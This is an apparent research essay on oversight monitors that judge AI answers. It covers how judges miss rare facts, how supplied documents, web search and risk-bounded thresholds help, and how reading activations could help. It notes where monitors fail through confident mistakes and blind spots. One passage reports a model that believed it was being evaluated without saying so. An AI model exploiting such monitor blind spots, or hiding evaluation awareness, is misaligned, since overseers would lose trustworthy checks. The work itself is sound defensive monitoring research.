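If a monitor's training data doesn't include the year a provincial museum opened, an overseer could give the monitor a directory page that does. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested the same judge models with and without the text that each answer had to agree with, and the text helped a great deal. In practice, though, someone must first notice that the monitor needs a document and then find the right one.

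### The same judge in two conditions

Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judge 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people marked whether a document supports a claim. The judges received only the claim in one condition and both the claim and the document in the other. They were scored on *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty claims that a judge flags and the share of sound claims that it passes, so guessing scores 0.5.

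The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Using a more capable judge made almost no difference in either condition, even though Opus costs at least ten times as much per token as Gemini.

A judge can catch errors without seeing the source text. On a set of news summaries, the judge flagged 93% of the false sentences without the article, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the false sentences and only 31% of the correct ones. A monitor that lacks a rare fact may therefore do more harm by rejecting true answers than by accepting false ones.

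These results are weaker evidence about memory than they seem, because many of the errors concern a particular document. In one example, an assistant told a user that the passages it had retrieved didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house, but one of them gave a price range. A judge would need to see the passages to catch that mistake, however much it knew, so it's no surprise that a stronger judge failed to find such errors. A larger monitor might well do better on museum founding years, since larger models know more rare facts.

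A test with factual questions is closer to the museum case. The judge scored 0.645 when it saw only the question and a proposed answer, 0.852 when it also saw a supporting passage, and 0.919 when it saw the correct answer instead of the passage. Oddly, when the judge had neither the passage nor the correct answer, hiding the question improved its score by 0.145. It rejected 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it didn't.

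Kumar and colleagues suggest that seeing the question led the judge to work out its own answer and compare the proposed one with it. However, the two prompts also differed in wording. A judge that can't see the question has little evidence except how the answer is written, so the wrong answers in this dataset may have been recognisable by their style.

All three researchers work for the company Hosho. Before running the experiments, they recorded predictions with numerical pass marks. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met their mark and 50 went in the predicted direction. They kept the record in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet check it. Most of the numerical predictions from their theory failed, but the contrast between informed and uninformed judges held up across datasets and judges.

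### How much of the source a judge needs

The judge found almost as many errors with a small part of the source as with all of it. On 166 answers to questions, Kumar and colleagues gave it just the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text. It found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, which was enough to fail the test's pass mark. These figures depend on a small language model that decided whether each complaint matched a marked error.

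For the museum, one line of a directory page might therefore be enough, if it is the right line. Giving the judge the right source cut false alarms from 12.4 to 7.5 per error-free answer, while giving it a source for a different question raised them to 20.9. Mixing the right source with up to ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by only 2 to 5 percentage points, so an overseer who is unsure which page is relevant would do better to supply several than to guess at one.

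A checker that has the source text needs little knowledge of its own. Kumar and colleagues built a checker from a small model that only decides whether one text follows from another. It found slightly more errors than the language model given the source (92.7% against 91.5%) and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It performed close to chance on summaries, where it treated paraphrases as unsupported, but this problem is less likely with a fact such as a founding year, which can be paraphrased in few ways.

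### Revising on bad advice

A false alarm does more harm if the overseen model changes its answer in response. Kumar and colleagues sent the judge's reports to the model that wrote the answers, let it revise once, and checked the results automatically. As a control, they told the model to revise without a report.

| | Instructions (requirements met) | Factual questions (correct) | Arithmetic (correct) |
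|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Uninformed judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No report, only "revise" | 87% | 74% | 69% |

When the task was to follow instructions, the uninformed judge's reports led the model to meet 90 requirements it had missed but break 331 it had already met. On a smaller set of responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 68% over three rounds. This judge is an extreme case, though, because it couldn't see the instructions at all.

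The factual questions are a better guide to monitoring because the uninformed judge saw the question and lacked only the supporting passage. Accuracy fell by about four points when the model received that judge's reports, but it fell by three when the model received no report, so most of the loss may come from asking a model to reconsider correct answers. In a follow-up with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, reports from the uninformed judge lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, while reports from the informed judge raised it by 15.7. Two repeat runs gave similar results.

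### Letting the judge search

An overseer can't attach the right document to every answer by hand. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, describe a system in which the judge searches the web only when it is unsure:

1. The judge reads the question and the answer and replies "True" or "False". The system calculates its uncertainty from p, the probability it gave to "True", as −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is highest when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1.
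2. If the uncertainty is below a first threshold, the system accepts the verdict.
3. Otherwise, it searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again.
4. If the new uncertainty is below a second threshold, the system accepts the new verdict. If not, it abstains and leaves the case to a person.

The search uses only the question. This is sensible for rare facts, because searching for the museum and a false "1889" together would favour pages that happen to contain that year.

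The table shows how often four judges were right about answers from Qwen3-8B, before and after a search, with no abstentions.

| Judge | TriviaQA, no search | TriviaQA, search | PopQA, no search | PopQA, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68% | 79% | 47% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71% | 84% | 44% | 88% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78% | 86% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 82% | 68% | 88% |

Searching helped the judges far more on PopQA, where most of the facts are rare. Without searching, two of the judges were wrong more often than right. The accuracies after searching are less impressive than they look, though, because a small model like Qwen3-8B probably gets most PopQA questions wrong. If it answered 20% correctly, a judge that rejected every answer would be right 80% of the time. On answers from the larger Llama-3.1-70B, searching raised the judges' accuracy from 60–66% to 75–77%.

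### What the risk guarantee promises

The system also guarantees, with 95% confidence, that no more than a user-set share of accepted verdicts, such as 20%, will be wrong. To set the thresholds, Badshah and colleagues run the judge on questions with known answers. For each pair of thresholds, they count the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, then calculate the highest error rate reasonably compatible with those counts.

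Suppose one pair of thresholds accepts 500 verdicts, of which 80 are wrong. The observed error rate is 16% and the upper bound is about 19%, so the pair passes. Another pair accepts 50 verdicts, of which 8 are wrong. The observed rate is also 16%, but the smaller sample raises the upper bound to about 27%, so this pair fails. The system uses the passing pair that accepts the most verdicts.

The guarantee assumes that future questions resemble the calibration questions, that neither model changes, and that search results stay about as useful. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches three months later, many of the pages had changed, but error rates stayed under the limit.

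Strictly, the bound also applies only to thresholds chosen in advance, but the system tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the best. With Qwen3-8B as both the overseen model and the judge, correcting for this cut the share of PopQA verdicts accepted from 87% to zero at an error limit of 10%. At a limit of 20%, the system still accepted all of them. The correction is very cautious, and error rates stayed within the limit in the tests without it.

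The bigger problem for rare facts is that the guarantee covers only the average error rate. Say the system accepts 900 verdicts on common facts, of which 5% are wrong, and 100 on rare facts, of which half are wrong. That makes 95 errors in 1,000, which satisfies a limit of 10% even though the verdicts on rare facts are no better than chance. An overseer who cares about rare facts would have to calibrate on them separately, which requires rare facts with known answers.

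### Does uncertainty reveal a blind spot?

The system searches only if the judge is uncertain, so it depends on the judge being uncertain when it lacks a fact. An example from Badshah and colleagues shows how this could go wrong. Asked who voices Jack Kahuna Laguna in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, Qwen3-8B answered Steve Carell. The judge, Qwen3-14B, approved the answer and called it "a well-documented fact". After reading search results that named Johnny Depp, it changed its verdict.

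Badshah and colleagues ran the search for every question during testing, so the example shows that a search can correct this mistake, but not that the judge's uncertainty would have triggered one. If the judge gave "True" a probability near 1, a deployed system would accept the verdict without searching. Confident wording doesn't prove that the probability was high, and Badshah and colleagues don't report it for this case.

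The judges' overall results suggest that they often make confident mistakes on rare facts. Without searching, the Qwen3-8B judge was right about 44% of PopQA answers. If its uncertainty perfectly separated right verdicts from wrong ones, the system could accept all of the right ones plus enough wrong ones to reach the 20% error limit, or 55% of all verdicts. It could actually accept only 3%. The table gives both percentages for each judge.

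| Judge | TriviaQA, perfect separation | TriviaQA, actual | PopQA, perfect separation | PopQA, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85% | 47% | 59% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 59% | 55% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 87% | 81% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 77% | 85% | 21% |

The safety margin in the guarantee accounts for only a few points of these gaps. A judge's uncertainty is a fairly good guide to which verdicts to trust on TriviaQA, but a poor one on PopQA, where the judge has the most blind spots. Calibrating on PopQA alone at least exposes the problem, because the system then sends nearly every case to search. If the system were calibrated on a mixed set of questions, good results on common facts could justify a looser threshold that lets through confident mistakes about rare ones.

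The judge's hidden states may contain a better signal. Badshah and colleagues trained an add-on to predict from those states whether the judge's verdict was right. With a limit of 5%, the whole system accepted 71% of PopQA verdicts with the add-on and none with the probability of "True". The 71% includes verdicts made after a search, so it doesn't show how much better the add-on is at deciding when to search.

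It's also unclear how much of the benefit of searching comes from the search results. On HotpotQA with a limit of 20%, the system accepted 5% of verdicts without a second stage and 74% with one. When Badshah and colleagues used the second prompt but left the space for search results empty, it still accepted 57%, so about three-quarters of the improvement came from changing the prompt. They write that no version without retrieval exceeded 7%, but their table contradicts this. They didn't report the empty-results control for PopQA, where search results probably matter more.

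### When the search fails

Badshah and colleagues describe four reasons why an error can remain after a search. An ambiguous question can bring up irrelevant pages. The results can be on topic but lack the necessary fact. The judge can misread results that do contain it, for instance by rejecting an answer because the wording differs. Finally, the program that compares the answer with the reference can treat two equivalent answers as different. They give no counts for these causes, but they found that searching made the judge less certain on 14% of PopQA questions and 29% of HotpotQA questions.

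The document that contains a rare fact may not be in the search index. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested a system that uses retrieved text to answer questions about pictures. The system was right 74% of the time about subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more than 10,000 views a month, and 41% of the time about those with fewer than 100. In a sample of 1,200 failures, the subject was missing from the collection 26% of the time, and in another 12% it was there but the search missed it. The system also had to recognise the subject in a picture, which is probably harder for obscure subjects, so retrieval may explain only part of the difference in accuracy.

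Even so, searching can help most with obscure subjects. *Think Before You Link* (2026) describes a model that matches names to Wikipedia entries. Searching improved its accuracy by 3.8% overall and by 18.8% for entities with little information in Wikidata. Failed searches caused 72% of the remaining errors.

The search program can also miss things, particularly if it relies on an embedding model. According to *RPDR* (2026), rare names appear too seldom in such models' training data for the models to distinguish them, so a search for an obscure person called John tends to match other Johns. *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a search based on one subject, such as a church, would find the page on a related one, such as its architectural style. Each search ranked the right page among 799 unrelated pages and succeeded if that page came in the top 50. Contriever,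 a widely used embedding model, succeeded about 11% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

Taghavi and colleagues could partly predict which pages a search would miss from the pages' embeddings alone, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 between predicted and actual success rates. An overseer could use this to identify such pages in advance and add text that makes them easier to find. But their test didn't search for subjects by name. A question about the provincial museum contains the museum's name, so a plain keyword search may find the page even if an embedding model misses it.

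A judge could also plan its own searches and try again when the first one fails. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges that gather evidence or check their own work in stages, and found uneven improvements over simpler ones. The comparison used benchmarks of human preferences, so it gives little evidence about how these judges handle obscure facts. A web search also can't find the museum's founding year if the only pages that give it are in the overseen model's private training data.

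### Reading the overseen model's activations

Because the overseen model may know the fact, another remedy is to have the monitor read that model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text, including its hidden states. A self-probe is a simple way to do this, but it beat an external probe by only a few hundredths of AUC.

Newer tools turn activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description carries. Anthropic used this method to test Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't mention it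 in its output.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) reported that Anthropic was running monitors in production based on tools that translate activations into text. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey says the team is developing them anyway because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitors that read only text may catch less.

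These monitors look mainly for unwanted behaviour, and how well they would work for rare facts is an open question. They seem most promising when the overseen model answers "I don't know" but has 1887 in memory, because no outside document can show what a model has stored but left out of its answer. The describing model also starts as a copy of the overseen model, so it should be able to describe a fact that an outside monitor never learned. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't directly train the descriptions to be faithful, and even a faithful description would repeat the overseen model's mistakes.

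## Testing whether the advantage sits on rare facts

If the overseen model's self-knowledge advantage is largest on rare facts, reading its activations would help most with those facts. No known study has compared a self-probe with an external probe separately for rare and common facts, although three studies from 2026 come close.

### The nearest experiments

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) mapped which facts models know in English and Arabic, and sorted the facts into ten groups by popularity. Even in the most popular group, every model lacked at least 58% of the facts. When one model's unknown facts were used to predict another's, 76–99% of the predictions were right, but picking facts at random would be right 80% of the time for a model that lacks 80% of them. The facts that models knew overlapped much less. Even within one model family, the overlap was 0.50 in English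 and 0.40 in Arabic, where 1 would mean identical knowledge.

The study also trained probes on each model's own hidden states, using 5,000 facts, half known and half unknown. A direct test has to compare such a probe with one that reads another model's hidden states, within each bin.

*LUMOS* (2026) traces knowledge from training data to a model's outputs and trains probes on hidden states. Its probes use questions paired with a right or wrong answer, so they measure whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, not whether it will produce the right one.

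Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, measured how many of 36 models recognised each of 4,685 people, tools and other entities. They also had models from three developers say which name in each pair they recognised better. The three rankings correlated with each other at about 0.90, but a model's ranking had almost no relation to what that model in particular knew. This is evidence against a self-knowledge advantage on obscure names, but only in what models report about themselves, and their hidden states may contain more.

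### A proposed design

The missing experiment could run as follows:

1. Choose two models with public training data and similar accuracy. OLMo-2-1B and Pythia-1.4B are one possible pair, with scores of about 14% and 9% on PopQA.
2. Count the documents in each corpus that state each fact, using a language model to confirm that the text answers the question, as Gu and colleagues did for *NanoKnow*.
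3. Sort the facts into bins. *NanoKnow* used 1–5, 6–20, 21–50 and more than 50 documents. The last bin would need splitting, since many TriviaQA facts appear in thousands.
4. Keep only facts whose two counts fall in the same bin. Otherwise a bin could favour whichever model's corpus covered its facts better.
5. Train a self-probe and an external probe on equal numbers of questions from every bin, then compare their AUCs on new questions within each bin.

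Step 5 matters because a probe trained on common facts may work less well on rare ones. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), a small neural-network probe for Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.76 on TriviaQA, which it was trained on, and 0.68 on PopQA.

The LMEnt models would make the counting easier, because Gottesman and colleagues have already labelled the models' whole training corpus. But the models answer only 7.4% of PopQA correctly, or about 740 in 10,000 questions, and few of those correct answers concern rare facts. The models also all trained on the same Wikipedia text, so any two could differ only because of size, length of training and chance.

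### What else changes with frequency

Models are less accurate on rare facts, and how often two models disagree also changes with rarity. Giordano and Razniewski found that GPT-5.4's recall rose sharply with popularity while Llama 4 Scout's barely changed, so the disagreement rate for such a pair would differ between popularity bins. This could alter the measured advantage even if self-knowledge stayed the same, because an external probe relies more on signs of its own model's success when the two models usually agree.

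One remedy is to give every bin the same mix of four kinds of question: both models right, both wrong, only the overseen model right, and only the monitor right. Accuracy and the disagreement rate are then equal across bins. However, matching makes the rare bin less typical of rare facts, because few rare facts are known to both models, so researchers should report the results before and after matching.

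The subject matter of the questions can also distort the comparison. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tried to predict Llama-3-8B's errors without using Llama. They passed each question to an embedding model with 22.7 million parameters, too small to store many facts, and trained a classifier on its output. The AUC ranged from 0.67 on Mintaka to 0.83 on ParaRel, another set of factual questions. Much of the classifier's predictive power came from recognising topics on which Llama does well or badly.

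| ParaRel questions | Question-only classifier | Probe on Llama | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topics in training and test | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Different topics in training and test | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |

The probe's lead doubled although the model was the same. If the rare bin contained mostly museums and the common bin mostly capitals, a similar effect could be mistaken for an effect of frequency. Each bin should have the same mix of topics and question types, and its own question-only baseline. Adding the document counts to the external probe's input would also help. If that removed the advantage, the self-probe would have been detecting only how common a fact is, which an overseer with both corpora already knows.

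Refusals should be analyzed separately. *Generalizable Probes* reports that models asked for clarification far more often on PopQA than on TriviaQA, because PopQA's obscure names are often ambiguous. A probe that predicts these requests is detecting ambiguity in the question rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

Lucky guesses are harder to handle. Calderon and colleagues asked each question eight times and required most of the gradable answers to be right, which removes many guesses. But the rival hypothesis predicts that guesses will shrink the advantage in the rarest bin. Researchers should therefore calculate the advantage with and without this filter, since a peak that appears only without it would be due to guessing.

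### How many questions the test needs

The samples in studies so far are too small for this test. When an AUC is near 0.5 and half of n disagreements are positive cases, its standard error is about √(1/(3n)). For a bin of 400 disagreements, that is 0.029, which is larger than the average advantage of 0.022 that Ashuach and colleagues found among the three smaller models.

The test must also compare one advantage with another, which adds uncertainty:

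- The variance of one probe's AUC is 1/(3n).
- The advantage is the difference between two AUCs, so its variance is 2(1 − r)/(3n), where r is the correlation between the two probes' sampling errors. If r is 0.5, this is again 1/(3n).
- The difference between the advantages in two separate bins has twice that variance, 2/(3n).
- For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.03 at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error must be no more than 0.03/2.8, or 0.0107.

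Setting 2/(3n) equal to 0.0107² gives n ≈ 5,800 disagreements per bin. If the models disagree on 20% of questions, each bin needs 29,000 questions. A bin of rare facts where they disagree on 12% needs about 48,000.

Nobody has published r for these probes, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table shows the disagreements needed per bin.

| True difference between bins | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
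|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 26,000 | 13,000 | 5,200 |
| 0.03 | 11,600 | 5,800 | 2,300 |
| 0.05 | 4,200 | 2,100 | 840 |

Ashuach and colleagues found between 1,588 and 2,320 disagreements per pair of models on TriviaQA. If these are split into a rare half and a common half, and r is 0.5, the smallest detectable difference in advantage between the halves is about 0.07 to 0.08, more than three times the average advantage. Even a difference of 0.03 is optimistic, since it would require an advantage of something like 0.007 in one half and 0.037 in the other. Averaging AUCs over layers may reduce the noise a little, but differences between training runs would add to it.

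A cheaper version would split each bin by whether the monitor's own answer was right, calculate the advantage within each half, and average the two. This prevents the external probe's signal from working in reverse, and it also uses the questions on which the models agree. Suppose each model is right on half of N questions and they disagree on 20%. Each half then has 0.4N cases of one outcome and 0.1N of the other, so the variance of an AUC is

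(1/12) × (1/0.4N + 1/0.1N) ≈ 1.04/N.

Averaging the two halves reduces this to 0.52/N, compared with 1.67/N when only disagreements count, so each bin would need about 9,100 questions instead of 29,000. But if part of the advantage on disagreements comes from that reversed signal, the true difference between bins would also be smaller, which could cancel the saving. Halving that difference would quadruple the number of questions needed.

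PAQ, which Gottesman and colleagues used, has 65 million questions generated from Wikipedia passages, which is enough for either version. The hard part would be finding enough rare facts that the models answer correctly.

### Checking predictions of blind spots

Researchers could separately test, with much less effort, whether document counts predict which facts a monitor lacks. They would first use one set of questions to estimate how the monitor's recall of a fact depends on how many documents in its corpus mention it. They would then rank new claims by the predicted chance that the monitor lacks the relevant fact, divide the ranking into ten groups, and measure how often the monitor's verdict is wrong in each.

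The claims should be the overseen model's real answers, half right and half wrong in every group, so that guessing gives an error rate of 50%. Distinguishing a 40% error rate from a 30% one with 80% power requires about 350 claims per group, or 3,500 in all.

The ranking may use only the counts an overseer would have, which are those for the claimed year and the museum. Using the count for the correct year would make the predictions look better than any overseer could achieve. A false "1889" will usually have a count near zero, so the ranking could also seem to work just by separating false claims from true ones. Researchers should therefore report errors on true and false claims separately. A monitor that rejects everything unfamiliar would do badly on rare true claims but well on rare false ones.

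Counting documents is worthwhile only if it beats simpler methods. Wikipedia page views are the obvious baseline. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared page views with the probability that 22 models assigned to an entity's name, and found an average correlation of 0.70, ranging from 0.51 to 0.85. But as Li and Shi point out, page views are undefined for anything without an article.

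The other baseline is the monitor's stated confidence. Asking repeatedly would be better than asking once. Moran and Whiting put the same question to a model 20 times and used the share of yes answers. Confidence can mislead, though. In one example from Badshah and colleagues, a judge confidently approved a wrong answer and changed its verdict only after seeing search results.

The two baselines, page views and confidence, may be much stronger together. When Ni and colleagues added popularity measures to models' confidence in their own answers, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254. Some of that fall could come from lowering all confidence scores, but a measure of how well confidence matched correctness also rose, from 77% to 84%. Their popularity measures included how often the subject and the answer appear together, so document counts may account for part of the improvement.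 A fair test of the counts would compare a predictor that uses page views, confidence and document counts with one that uses only page views and confidence. With 3,500 claims and a 35% error rate, the test could detect a difference of about 0.03 in AUC if the errors of the two predictors again correlate at 0.5.

### Which results would count

Researchers should decide how to interpret the results before they collect the data, and they should include a category for inconclusive results. Kumar and colleagues set pass marks in advance. One of their predictions required a correlation of at least 0.30, and they found a correlation of about zero. But one of the measures hardly varied, so this result is only weak evidence against the underlying idea.

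The probe test needs at least three bins, because two can't reveal a peak. The rarest bin must include facts that the overseen model mostly fails to recall, or the test might not reach the peak.

| Self-knowledge advantage across the bins | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Rises towards the rarest bin and is significantly larger there than in the common bin | Supports the hypothesis |
| Significantly larger in the middle than at both ends | Supports the rival |
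| Largest for common facts | Supports neither |
| About equal, with intervals narrow enough to exclude a difference of 0.03 | Supports neither |
| Varies, but not after matching topics, accuracy and disagreement rates | Supports neither |
| About equal, with intervals that include a difference of 0.03 | No verdict |

With 5,800 disagreements per bin, a measured difference of zero would have a 95% interval of about ±0.02, which is narrow enough to exclude a difference of 0.03. With a dataset the size of TriviaQA, the interval would be at least ±0.05, so the same result would be inconclusive.

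The blind-spot test can succeed even if the probe test supports neither hypothesis. If the monitor's errors rise with the predicted chance that it lacks the fact, and the counts improve on the prediction from page views and confidence combined, fact frequency predicts where this monitor fails. If errors rise but the counts add nothing, the blind spots are real and an overseer can find them without searching a corpus. If errors stay flat although recall falls, the monitor can probably recognise facts it cannot recall, and recall tests are the wrong way to look for its blind spots.
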